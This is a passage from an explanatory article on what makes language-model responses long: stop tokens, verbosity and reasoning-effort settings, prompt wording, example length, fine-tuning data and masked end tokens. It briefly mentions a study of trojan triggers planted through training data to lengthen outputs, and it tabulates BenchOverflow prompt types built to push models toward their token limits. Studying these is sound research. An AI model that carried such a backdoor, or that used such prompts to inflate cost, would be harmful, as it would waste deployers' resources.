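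Layout also affects when hosted models stop, though in the case Anthropic documents, the response is too short. If a developer adds text directly after a tool result, Claude may return an empty response of two or three tokens. Anthropic explains that Claude picks up the pattern that the user always speaks after a tool result, so it ends its turn. Sending the tool result without the extra text fixes this.

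These faults are fairly easy to tell from ordinary wordiness. The answer itself may be a normal length, but a new user message, a run of role labels or unrelated text follows it, and the stop reason is usually the token limit. Such a fault might explain Phi-3-mini's very long responses to questions about tweets, although their average length alone cannot confirm it. Correcting the configuration only helps if the model learned to produce an end token during training, as a reply in *How to convert from base to instruct* points out.

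### OpenAI's verbosity setting

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it added a verbosity setting that can be set to low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes it as a way to "hint" that the model should write more or less. The reference text in OpenAI's programming library uses a stronger word, "constrains", but according to the help page, the setting influences the level of detail and imposes no hard limit. Developers can combine it with a token limit, and one OpenAI example pairs low verbosity with a limit of 200 tokens.

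OpenAI demonstrated the setting on gpt-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. One prompt asked for a poem about a boy and his first pet dog, and the other for a Python program that sorts a million random numbers. The output counts, in tokens, were:

| Verbosity | Poem | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 560 | 575 |
| Medium | 849 | 943 |
| High | 1,288 | 2,381 |

From low to high verbosity, the count rose 2.3-fold for the poem and 4.1-fold for the program. For the program, the low setting produced a plain script with no explanation. At medium, the model added an introduction, a check that the numbers were in order, and notes. At high, it added command-line options, a second sorting method, usage examples and tips. The low version already did what the prompt asked, so much of the default response was unnecessary.

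Six responses are too few to support OpenAI's conclusion that the verbosity setting "reliably" scales length while preserving correctness. The published code made one request for each prompt at each level, and the same model can write responses of different lengths to the same prompt. The differences are large enough to make the direction of the effect plausible, but the exact ratios could easily change on a second run.

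The token counts also understate how much the verbosity setting changed what the user would read in this example. They cover the total output, including any reasoning, and the code left reasoning effort at its default of medium. The low-verbosity script has fewer than 400 characters, so it could not fill 575 tokens even if every character were a separate token. The rest was presumably reasoning. The high-verbosity response is about four times as long as the low-verbosity one in tokens, but more than ten times as long in characters.

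For OpenAI's 2026 models, *Using GPT-5.6* similarly recommends using verbosity to set the usual level of detail and the prompt to specify what a particular task needs. In its deployment checklist, OpenAI adds that lower verbosity returns responses faster because the model generates less text. For code, OpenAI expects medium and high verbosity to give longer output with a clearer structure.

The same verbosity level can produce responses of different lengths on different models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and describes GPT-6 Astra as inclined towards detailed, formatted responses. A developer who changes models should therefore measure response lengths again, even if the settings stay the same.

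How the verbosity setting works internally is not public. In the forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one developer complained that low verbosity had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Another replied that it worked consistently at every level of reasoning effort, and claimed that OpenAI converts the setting into a line in a hidden prompt requesting a verbosity of 1, 2 or 5 on a ten-point scale. That would fit OpenAI's description of the setting as a hint, but it is unconfirmed. The complaint is easier to check, because a developer can compare the visible text of several responses at low verbosity with several at high, using the same kind of repeated test as for temperature.

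### Reasoning effort

Lowering reasoning effort can shorten a model's reasoning, which reduces cost and latency, without shortening the answer the user reads. It is easy to mistake for a verbosity setting because both change the number of output tokens.

Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the effort setting controls "how much the model thinks rather than how much it says". Lowering it can reduce the reasoning without reliably shortening the visible response. Anthropic also says the model's default responses are longer than those of earlier Opus models, and it advises developers who want shorter ones to ask for them in the prompt. Anthropic gives no measurements, but it has little reason to understate what its own setting can do, and YapBench also found that turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on visible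 length.

Turning reasoning off can add unwanted text. Anthropic warns that with reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes internal tags, or an instruction meant for a tool, into the response the user sees. Anthropic recommends keeping reasoning on at low effort for most tasks, which it says performs better at a similar cost.

To measure how effort affects visible length, a deployer has to count the visible text separately from the reasoning. In GPT-5.6's "pro" mode, which does extra work before returning a single answer, the reported total also includes the tokens from that work. Counting the characters in the returned text excludes those tokens.

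## How do prompts and their examples lengthen responses?

A prompt can make responses longer by asking for more than the user needs. It can also contain long text, such as example answers, whose length the model matches. The evidence for the second effect is stronger. In one experiment, longer example answers more than doubled the length of the model's answers to the same task.

Deployers can easily cause both effects by accident, because a system prompt applies to every request. A deployer may write "be thorough" with difficult questions in mind, but the instruction also applies when someone asks what time a shop closes.

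### Instructions to be thorough

Changing one word in a prompt can make the response several times longer. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) measured this on four open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about hidden triggers that an attacker plants through training data, but these four were control models without any trigger. The basic prompt gave the model an account of a legal case followed by "Tersely summarize the above text." The researchers then replaced "Tersely" with each of ten words that suggest length, such as "exhaustive", "explain" and "prolong". Averaged over 200 cases, every word lengthened every model's summaries, to roughly 5.5 to 8.3 times the terse length. Even "furthermore", which makes little sense as an instruction, gave about seven times the terse length on all four models.

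The size of the effect depends a lot on how Li and colleagues had trained the models. They had fine-tuned them on pairs of summaries, with one sentence of about 30 tokens for "Tersely" and a paragraph of about 157 tokens for "Verbosely". The models had therefore already learned two lengths for this task, and a new word only had to switch them from one to the other. An assistant without that training might change its response length much less. Still, the result suggests that a word can lengthen a response without mentioning length.

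Popular assistants also write at great length when a prompt calls for it. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of plain-language prompt on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from descriptions and examples. The researchers ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on every model, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per response.

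| Kind of prompt | Example | Effect on length | Refusals, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit amount | 1,200 trivia questions about space | Often reaches the limit | 10–82% |
| Token-heavy text | The numbers 1 to 10,000 written as words | Often reaches the limit | 7–61% |
| Quotation | The full text of *Common Sense* | Some very long responses | 5–81% |
| Endless task | A poem that never ends | Some very long responses | 1–10% |
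| Detail on each item | 20 literary works with three interpretations of each | Some very long responses | 0–24% |
| Change of form | The UN Charter as a musical score | Moderate increase | 6–70% |
| Huge category | Every integer that fits in 32 bits | Moderate increase | 45–93% |
| Role-play | A shipwreck story told among the survivors | Moderate increase | 0–1% |
| Step-by-step working | Adding the integers to 1,000,000 one by one | Moderate increase | 0–10% |

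Most of the nine kinds of prompt raised the share of responses over 1,000 tokens on most models. For comparison, Feiglin and colleagues used ordinary requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants. They report that responses to these requests rarely exceeded 1,000 tokens, but at least 23% of GPT-5's must have, because they averaged 1,933 tokens with a limit of 5,000. GPT-5's count probably includes hidden reasoning, so its visible responses may well have been shorter.

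Most responses to the nine kinds of prompt are not over-long, since 1,200 trivia questions, for example, need thousands of tokens. The clearer failures came when a model declined a request and then wrote at length anyway. In some of these, the model said the full task would take too long, offered a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens.

Feiglin and colleagues then added a reminder to each prompt: "Please provide a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration." Very long responses became less common for all nine kinds of prompt on most models, and the offers of a short version were no longer followed by thousands of tokens. Token-heavy prompts responded least. On the ordinary requests, where length was more likely to be surplus, the reminder had these effects on six of the models:

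| Model | Mean tokens | With reminder | Fully answered | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465 | 150 | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 86% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 | 70 | 78% | 33% |

One sentence in the prompt cut the mean length by 29% to 93%, so much of these models' usual length depends on what the prompt says. But the share of full answers also fell for every model except GPT-5, mostly because full answers became partial ones, so some of the missing text had been useful. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and human reviewers largely agreed with it on 100 samples. The published grading prompt contains the response but not the user's request, so the exact percentages from the grading are somewhat uncertain.

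### Required sections and formats

A required format sets a minimum amount of text, and models closely follow the number of parts it asks for. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), a model asked for a certain number of sentences or bullet points nearly always produced exactly that number. It wrote shorter sentences when asked for more of them, but the total length still grew. One-sentence summaries averaged 50.3 words, while eight-sentence summaries averaged 22.0 words per sentence, or about 176 words in total.

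A system prompt that requires a summary, background, analysis, risks and next steps will probably also lengthen the answer to a question that needed one sentence. The model can't omit a section without breaking the instructions, so it has to write something under "risks" even if only to say that there are none worth mentioning. Nested requirements multiply. The BenchOverflow prompt about 20 literary works requires three interpretations of each, which makes 60 in total, though neither number looks large.

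How closely a model follows a requested format depends on its training. In an older test, *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), asking for a set number of paragraphs lengthened the responses of models built on Mistral-7B, but none of the wordings tested had any effect on models built on Llama-2-7B.

### Requests to explain or check

The instruction "Explain your answer" adds an explanation to every response, even when the user only wanted the result. A well-known version is the instruction to work step by step, which researchers introduced because it improved accuracy on difficult problems. *Chain of Draft* (2025) points out that a model given this instruction writes detailed reasoning even for a simple arithmetic problem about lollipops that needs only one equation. The paper proposes asking for minimal notes at each step instead.

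Many current models already reason before they answer, so asking for visible steps can in effect repeat that reasoning in the text the user has to read. Anthropic warns that asking Claude Opus 5 to write out its reasoning word for word may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. Anthropic's sample system prompt instructs the model to give only a high-level summary when a user asks for an explanation, unless the user specifically wants depth.

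Instructions to check the work can cause a similar excess. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 verifies its own work without being told to, so a prompt that also says "double-check your answer" or requires a final verification step makes it check too much. Anthropic advises deployers to remove such instructions and reports that doing so saves tokens with no loss in quality, though it gives no figures. The advice is specific to this model, and instructions that helped an earlier model may now cause excessive checking.

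Some of the extra checking happens in hidden reasoning or tool calls, where it costs money but doesn't lengthen the visible response. But checking can also add text that the user sees. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 comments on its corrections to earlier statements more than previous models did, and suggests telling it to mention only corrections that would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions.

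### Leaner prompts and total tokens

Both companies now recommend shorter system prompts for their newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old instructions conflicted. A single request could contain instructions not to add comments and to leave documentation as appropriate, and the model had to reason about which to follow. Anthropic also moved the instructions on verification into separate files that the agent loads only when needed.

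In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts reduced total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%, while scores rose by roughly 10–15%. The general method was to remove repeated instructions and examples and to simplify tool descriptions. OpenAI calls the ranges "directional" and does not break the results down by type of change.

These savings could occur without changing what the user reads. Total tokens normally include reasoning, tool calls, the visible response and the prompt, which the software resends with every model call. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each with a 10,000-token system prompt, and writes 500 tokens per call. Leaving aside the growing conversation, the total is 210,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are output. Cutting the system prompt to 4,000 tokens reduces the total to 90,000, a saving of 57%, even if the agent writes the same text.

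OpenAI's comparison is therefore good evidence that a long prompt can waste tokens, but weak evidence that it lengthens responses. A shorter prompt could even lead to longer responses if the deleted text limited their length. The old Claude Code prompt restricted code comments to one short line. The new one tells the model to match the comments in the surrounding code, so the model will now write long comments in a project that already has them. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeating the same tests, which also helps identify which part of the prompt changed the response length.

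### Why example length should carry over

Deployers often include a few example requests with ideal answers in the prompt. The model imitates these answers without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI advises developers to use examples of the length they want, because the examples "help the model continue the pattern".

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why a model would do this. Documents in the pretraining data are internally consistent. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Identifying the kind of document helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining rewards that ability. When a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was",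 it best fits a text that gives nationalities, so the likely next word is "Polish".

Xie and colleagues call the underlying kind of document a concept. If $c$ is a concept, the probability of an output is an average over all the concepts the prompt could have come from:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})\,dc.$$

The second factor is the weight of each concept given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one. The proof requires the examples to separate the right concept from the others clearly enough to outweigh the jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which are rare in ordinary documents. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial data with this structure, and the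 models learned from examples, consistent with the theory.

The proof doesn't cover length, because it assumes that all examples are equally long and that each answer is a single token, but the idea extends to length fairly directly. Some kinds of documents, such as quiz sheets, have short answers, while others, such as help forums, have long ones. The length of the example answers is therefore evidence about the kind of document, which affects how soon the end token becomes likely.

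Suppose there are only two kinds. After each sentence, an answer has a one-in-two chance of ending in the terse kind and a one-in-ten chance in the expansive kind, so the averages are two and ten sentences, as in the earlier example. If the example answers have lengths $L_1,\dots,L_n$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the terse kind as

$$\frac{p(\text{terse})}{p(\text{expansive})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(L_i\mid\text{terse})}{p(L_i\mid\text{expansive})}.$$

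A one-sentence answer has a probability of 1/2 under the terse kind and 1/10 under the expansive kind, so each such example multiplies the odds by five. If the model starts out 90% in favour of the expansive kind, the results are:

| One-sentence examples | Probability of the terse kind | Expected answer, in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 36% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 74% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 93% | 2.5 |

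Long examples are stronger evidence in this model. A ten-sentence answer is about 40 times as likely in an expansive document as in a terse one, which would almost always have stopped earlier. If the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the terse kind, one ten-sentence example raises the expected length from 2.8 sentences to 8.5. One long example could therefore undo the effect of a mostly concise prompt.

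The numbers are invented, and real assistants have had further training that gives them a default length. If that default is treated as the starting odds, the calculation predicts that examples will move responses from the default towards the examples' length, usually without reaching it, and that several examples of similar length will move them further than one.

### Experiments on example length

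In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of the examples in a prompt affects the length of the response. They kept the task fixed and asked two models to shorten a sentence from a news article. For the prompts, they randomly chose example summaries of a particular length from a pool of 200,000, then measured the length of the models' summaries.

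| Example summaries | Llama-2-13B-chat | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 6.4 words | 6.8 words |
| 10 words | 9.6 words | 10.6 words |
| 15 words | 12.5 words | 14.0 words |
| 20 words | 14.8 words | 16.3 words |

Output length rose at every step on both models, by 56% to 63% of the increase in the examples' length. As the calculation predicts, the outputs grew substantially but by less than the examples. The task may also have limited the longer summaries, since the sentences being summarized averaged only 24 words.

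Examples with longer summaries probably came from longer sentences, which could have skewed the comparison. A second version of the test reduces this problem by choosing examples based on the share of the original sentence they kept. When that share rose from 30% to 90%, the share GPT-4-turbo kept in its own summaries rose from 40% to 74%.

Examples can also correct a model that writes too much. Without examples, Llama-2-13B-chat kept about 23 percentage points more of each sentence than the reference summaries did, but with eight randomly chosen examples, it kept about four points less. Unsuitable examples made the summaries much too short. On two other datasets, the reference summaries kept over 70% of each sentence. When Do and colleagues took the examples from the news collection, whose summaries kept only 45%, the model kept 23 and 27 points less than the references. Examples from a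 better-matched collection reduced the gap to about five or six points.

This is good causal evidence for one narrow task and two older models. It doesn't show how much example length affects a current assistant's multi-paragraph answers, where a strong default length might weaken the effect.

Other results fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. In *GRAD* (2025), a system that generates short, focused examples led to shorter outputs, and fewer of them hit a 256-token limit, but its examples also differed in content. *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (2024) compared a wordy worked example with a concise one, but the concise prompt also said "Be concise", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the example.

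Models can also learn from the length of the examples in a prompt, even when length has nothing to do with the task. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), models sorted texts into two classes, and the examples of one class were all shorter than those of the other. The models became less accurate on new texts that broke this pattern. An average difference of a few tokens was enough to cause this, and more examples could make the bias worse. This result concerns the length of the input, not the response.

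*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) looked for a representation of output length in the model by transferring its internal state between tasks. The transfer always worked when both tasks called for a word repeated twice, and never when the second task called for three or four repetitions. The paper concludes that the model represents the exact number of output tokens. Fifteen cases are weak evidence for this, especially since the two tasks are practically identical when both call for two copies.

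### Earlier replies in the same conversation

A chat history has the same form as a set of examples, with each user message followed by an answer. By the same reasoning, a long reply early in a conversation makes the next one more likely to be long, and that reply, if long, becomes another long example.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used real conversations from two public collections to test how earlier assistant replies affect new ones. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, either the full history or a version that replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. The summaries reduced the median length of new responses by roughly 25% across the models. Quality did not suffer overall, and GPT-5, acting as judge, often preferred the responses written from the summarised history.

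Imitation of length is only one possible reason. Huang and colleagues found that with the full history, models tended to repeat earlier replies instead of dealing with the current message. A summary gives the model both a shorter example to follow and less text to repeat, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Three of the four models also produce reasoning before they answer, and some of the 25% may come from that reasoning. The earlier replies came from the original conversations, not from the models under test, so long replies can affect a model that didn't write them.

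*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split instructions into parts and revealed them over several messages. Models' answers grew longer as the conversation went on, and on five of six tasks, conversations with longer replies had worse results. The proposed explanation is that longer replies contain more assumptions, which confuse the model later.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found the opposite trend. In its text-only tests, the first attempt at an answer averaged 86 characters and the tenth 57. But when the same questions were asked in full in a single message, the answers were 18 characters long. Most of the extra text was there from the first attempt, before the model had any long replies of its own to imitate. The likelier cause is that the model had only part of the question, which fits the long replies that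 many models gave to unclear inputs on YapBench.

Users can easily avoid a long history by starting a new conversation when their question can be answered without the earlier text. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the user messages in their conversations as self-contained in this way. But removing the history from every message made responses much worse, so a deployer who wants to shorten it automatically would do better to summarise the earlier replies.

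## How does training data set a model's default length?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns when to stop from where the example responses end. Training on these examples changes the model itself, so their effect persists across conversations, even when the prompt doesn't mention length. In experiments, longer training responses have usually led to longer outputs, but the outputs often don't match the average length of the data because the mix of tasks and the base model also affect length.

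### Learning where to stop

During fine-tuning, the model receives a request $x$ and an example response with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the last of which is normally the end token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the tokens in the example. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe this as training towards a target that puts all the probability on a single token. The target for the end token is therefore 1 at the end of the example and 0 everywhere else. One of the maths solutions they print has 483 tokens, so it trains the model to stop once and to continue 482 times.

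The size of each adjustment depends on the end token's current probability $p$. Where an example ends, training raises the end token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Where an example continues, training lowers the score in proportion to $p$. Suppose the examples end at $a$ similar stopping points and continue at $b$ others. The adjustments balance when $a(1-p)=bp$, or

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The model learns how often the training examples ended at each kind of stopping point. Suppose there were 100 examples of ten sentences each, with a possible stopping point after every sentence. The examples would have ended at 100 of the 1,000 stopping points. If all stopping points looked alike, the end token's probability would be one in ten at each, and the model's responses would average ten sentences, like the examples.

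Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar match in a small test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on solutions to school maths problems and measured its responses to 50 new problems from the GSM8K test set. Some versions also had preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses.

| Training | Mean length in characters |
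|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions | 426 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 |
| 10,000 comparisons only | 568 |
| *Solutions in the training data* | *457* |

Fine-tuning closed about four-fifths of the gap in response length between the base model and the training data. Most of the added text was useful. The training solutions, which GPT-4o wrote, worked through each problem in numbered steps, while the base model often gave only the answer despite an instruction in its system prompt to give steps.

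The model with only preference training wrote the longest responses, which Raghavendra and colleagues describe as often "rambling". In one example, it wrote the same equation five times and never reached an answer. Preference training shows the model which of two responses is better but doesn't give it a response to copy token by token, which may be why it learned less well how to format and end a response. With only 50 test problems, a few repetitive responses could account for much of the extra length, and the difference between 426 and 446 characters means little.

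### Why the mix of tasks matters

A model can learn the right length for each kind of request only if it can distinguish between the kinds. For example, if quick questions in the training data always have one-sentence answers and requests for advice always have ten-sentence answers, a model that can tell the two apart learns both lengths.

If a model can't tell quick questions, answered in one sentence, from requests for advice, answered in ten, and its training data contain equal numbers of each, the end token has a probability of one half after the first sentence. Once the model starts a second sentence, the response looks like advice, so the end token becomes very unlikely until the end of the tenth. The model therefore writes one sentence half the time and ten the other half, never the average of 5.5. As a result, half the quick questions get answers ten times as long as they should be.

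Most requests contain some clue. Suppose a new request uses wording that is four times as common in quick questions as in requests for advice. If quick questions make up a share $s$ of the training data, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a one-sentence answer as

$$\frac{4s}{4s+(1-s)}.$$

| Quick questions in the data | Average example, in sentences | Chance of a one-sentence answer | Expected answer, in sentences |
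|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 7.8 | 57% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 31% | 7.2 |

The quick questions in the data always have one-sentence answers, but adding more advice to the data still lengthens the model's answers to requests that look like quick questions. With greedy decoding, the change is abrupt. The model always writes one sentence when quick questions make up 50% or 25% of the data, and always writes ten when they make up 10%.

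This problem doesn't show up in the average length of the examples. A dataset in which every answer has five or six sentences could have the same average as the even mix, but a model trained on it would rarely write answers of one sentence or ten.

Developers can reduce the confusion by stating the desired length in the training requests, as Li and colleagues did with "Tersely" and "Verbosely".

Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, used a similar approach for much longer texts. They found that four models struggled to write more than 2,000 words even when the prompt asked for more, and attributed this partly to fine-tuning data made up mostly of short responses. To create longer examples, they had one copy of a model write a response and another expand it to about twice the length. They then trained both copies on the expanded responses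 and repeated the process, roughly doubling the length of the outputs each round.

Because the same instruction now came with responses of very different lengths, depending on the round, Quan and colleagues added a length requirement to the instructions in the final training data. Alibaba used the method in its Qwen2.5 models, where it increased the maximum output from about 1,000 words to 8,000. This is good evidence that the length of the training responses limits how much a model can write on request. It is weaker evidence about default length, because the method was meant to produce long documents when a user wants them.

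### Training on the longest examples

The 2024 paper *Long Is More for Alignment* tested default length more directly. It proposed fine-tuning on only the longest responses in a dataset. The researchers took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with responses by an older OpenAI model. They compared these with all of Alpaca, the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected and written by hand. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest responses to improve their style and structure.

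The table gives the trained models' mean response length in characters. The percentages are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's response to GPT-4-Turbo's.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 (2.7%) | 450 (3.4%) | 556 (3.9%) |
| Highest-scored 1,000 | 745 (2.7%) | 502 (4.9%) | 540 (4.9%) |
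| Longest 1,000 | 1,810 (3.2%) | 937 (7.1%) | 1,104 (4.8%) |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 1,732 (6.0%) | 1,170 (11.7%) | 1,646 (8.4%) |
| LIMA | 1,360 (2.7%) | 1,197 (6.8%) | 1,097 (5.6%) |

Training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples produced responses about 1.9 to 2.4 times as long as training on the 1,000 highest-scored ones. Because both sets have the same source and size, this is strong evidence that the choice of data changes default length. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of example length, because tasks that need long answers, such as essays, are probably more common among the longest examples.

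The base model also affects length, as the same 1,000 examples led to responses nearly twice as long on Llama-2-7B as on Mistral-7B. Some Llama responses seem to have run until the token limit cut them off, since raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the average length from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. At least about one response in 20 must have reached the old limit, because each could gain at most 2,048 tokens.

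LIMA's results show that the average length of training responses is a poor guide to the length of a model's outputs. LIMA's responses are on average more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest 1,000, but in the researchers' own tests with Llama-2-7B, the two sets led to outputs of similar length. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on LIMA wrote less than the one trained on the Alpaca set, possibly because three-quarters of LIMA's examples come from online forums. If the test requests looked unlike forum questions, the model may not have applied the length it had learned from them.

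The researchers also tested whether the longest examples raised win rates only because judges prefer long responses. They took two other Llama-2-7B models, one trained on all of Alpaca and one on the highest-scored examples, and blocked the end token for the first 150 tokens. This made their responses about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples, but both judge models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, still preferred that model. The control is somewhat unfair to the other two models because the text they were forced to add is probably padding. It shows that adding arbitrary text doesn't close the gap, but judges could still reward length when the text is more natural.

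Two other checks are more convincing. When the researchers matched response lengths by changing the prompts on Mistral-7B, the judges again preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to disregard length also preferred that training data's responses to those from all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. Rewriting the examples nearly doubled Llama-2-7B's win rate while its responses became slightly shorter. Better content and style therefore explain at least part of the gain, although the next stage of training can still favour length itself.

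More training on long examples doesn't necessarily make a model wordier. When one Llama-2-7B model was trained on the rewritten examples, its responses became shorter after an early stage, while its win rate continued to rise. The researchers conclude that the model was learning better structure as well as length. Fewer runaway responses would also explain the pattern, but they don't report how many there were at each point in training.

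These models are old and had no preference training, so the exact ratios probably don't apply to current assistants. The paper also measures which responses judges prefer, not whether a shorter response would have been as useful. A developer who follows its advice can expect longer responses by default, and some of the added text may be unnecessary.

### Reasoning traces in ordinary answers

Recent training data often includes long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem, checks its steps and tries alternatives. A chat model with no separate reasoning stage may imitate these traces in the response the user reads.

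In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) added different proportions of long traces to the fine-tuning data for the chat versions of Mistral AI's small open models. A larger proportion improved scores on science and mathematics tests, but it also led to "excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking", which the researchers considered unnatural in a general chat model.

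One sample response to a problem about number bases starts with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step." Later comes "Wait, but let's check another way," and the response sets the problem up in a different form before giving the answer, 70. The checking may have helped the mathematics, but a user who wanted the answer would have to read through all of it.

The developers had paired the traces with special system prompts, which should have helped the model learn when to reason at length. They don't say whether the monologues also appeared without those prompts, and they give no figures for how the proportion of traces affected length. The result is credible as a description of what happened, but another developer couldn't use it to work out how many traces are too many.

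Liu and colleagues also compare how many tokens their models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 use to answer difficult science questions. They suggest that the two families "likely" differ in verbosity because Qwen 3 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks before its general training. This explanation is tentative because the two families also have different base models and training data.

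Ordinary fine-tuning on data that included reasoning traces made the smallest Ministral reasoning model (3 billion parameters) too wordy and repetitive, and some of its outputs never ended. The developers reduced the verbosity by training the model to match a larger model's full set of token probabilities instead of only the tokens in the examples.

Xie, Ban and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with this kind of change to the target. One of their datasets, OpenR1-15K, contains 15,000 maths solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model closely copied their length and monologue style. It gave the longest responses of all the versions tested, but averaged only 19.7% accuracy on five maths tests.

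Their own method, Target-SFT, uses a softer target. If $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the token in the example, the target is

$$p\times(\text{the example's token})+(1-p)\times(\text{other likely tokens}).$$

A second, already fine-tuned model helps choose the other likely tokens. When the example's token is unlikely, training pushes the model less strongly to copy it. In the printed examples, the tokens to which both models assigned low probability were often stylistic, such as "First", "Thus" and "So". The Qwen model trained this way wrote shorter responses and reached 41.2% accuracy.

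This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning on a wordy model's outputs can make another model wordy, and that strict imitation is partly responsible, but it comes from only one small model, one subject and one teacher. On the other two datasets where the researchers compared length and accuracy, trained models that wrote longer responses were generally more accurate, so the extra text may have included useful reasoning.

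The style of a teacher's outputs probably matters more than the teacher's reputation for wordiness. DeepSeek-R1's solutions include reasoning that an application can hide from users. A developer who wants a concise chat model could keep only the final answers in the training examples, though this might lose some of the accuracy that Mistral gained from the reasoning.

### Missing endings

A model can also fail to learn when to end a response because of a fault in how the software prepares the training data. Two possible faults can be inferred from how the loss works, but measurements of how often they occur are hard to find.

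The first involves the padding tokens that software usually adds to shorter examples so that all the examples it processes together have the same length. The software excludes padding from the loss because the model shouldn't learn to produce it. Some developers use the end token as the padding token. If the software excludes every copy of that token, it also excludes the real end token after each response.

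Training then never raises the end token's probability, but still lowers it wherever a response continues. In the formula above, $a$ is now zero, so training pushes $p$ towards zero at every stopping point. Even fine-tuning on concise examples could therefore produce a model that answers correctly and then keeps writing until it reaches the token limit.

A developer can check for this fault by inspecting the training targets for one example. The final target should be the end token, not a marker that makes the software ignore that position. Using a separate padding token prevents the problem, as does excluding padding by its position, which leaves the first end token in the loss.

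Truncation can also keep a model from learning where to stop. To save memory, developers set a maximum length for training examples, and the software may cut off anything beyond it, including the end token. Suppose it cuts every ten-sentence piece of advice after eight sentences. The model correctly learns to continue through the first eight, but none of the advice it trains on includes an ending. What it does after that depends on its earlier training and on what it learned from other kinds of examples.

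Short examples fit within the maximum length and keep their endings, so a model with this fault may stop normally after a quick answer but run on when a request needs a long one. If end tokens are masked, even short answers are likely to run on. If the software adds an end token after cutting a long example, the model may instead learn to stop mid-sentence.

Filtering can keep truncated examples out of the training data. Xie, Ban and colleagues kept only DeepSeek-R1 solutions shorter than 3,072 tokens, the maximum length in their training setup. Quan and colleagues discarded expanded responses that didn't end with normal punctuation, which removes many unfinished texts. Dropping long examples also changes the mix of tasks, so a developer who needs the model to write long documents may have to raise the maximum length instead.

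Runaway responses alone don't prove that the endings were missing. The smallest Ministral model also produced endless text, and the developers reduced the problem by changing the training target. Inspecting the targets is more reliable, but it requires access to the training data, which users of closed models don't have.

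## Why do preference-based rewards favour longer responses?

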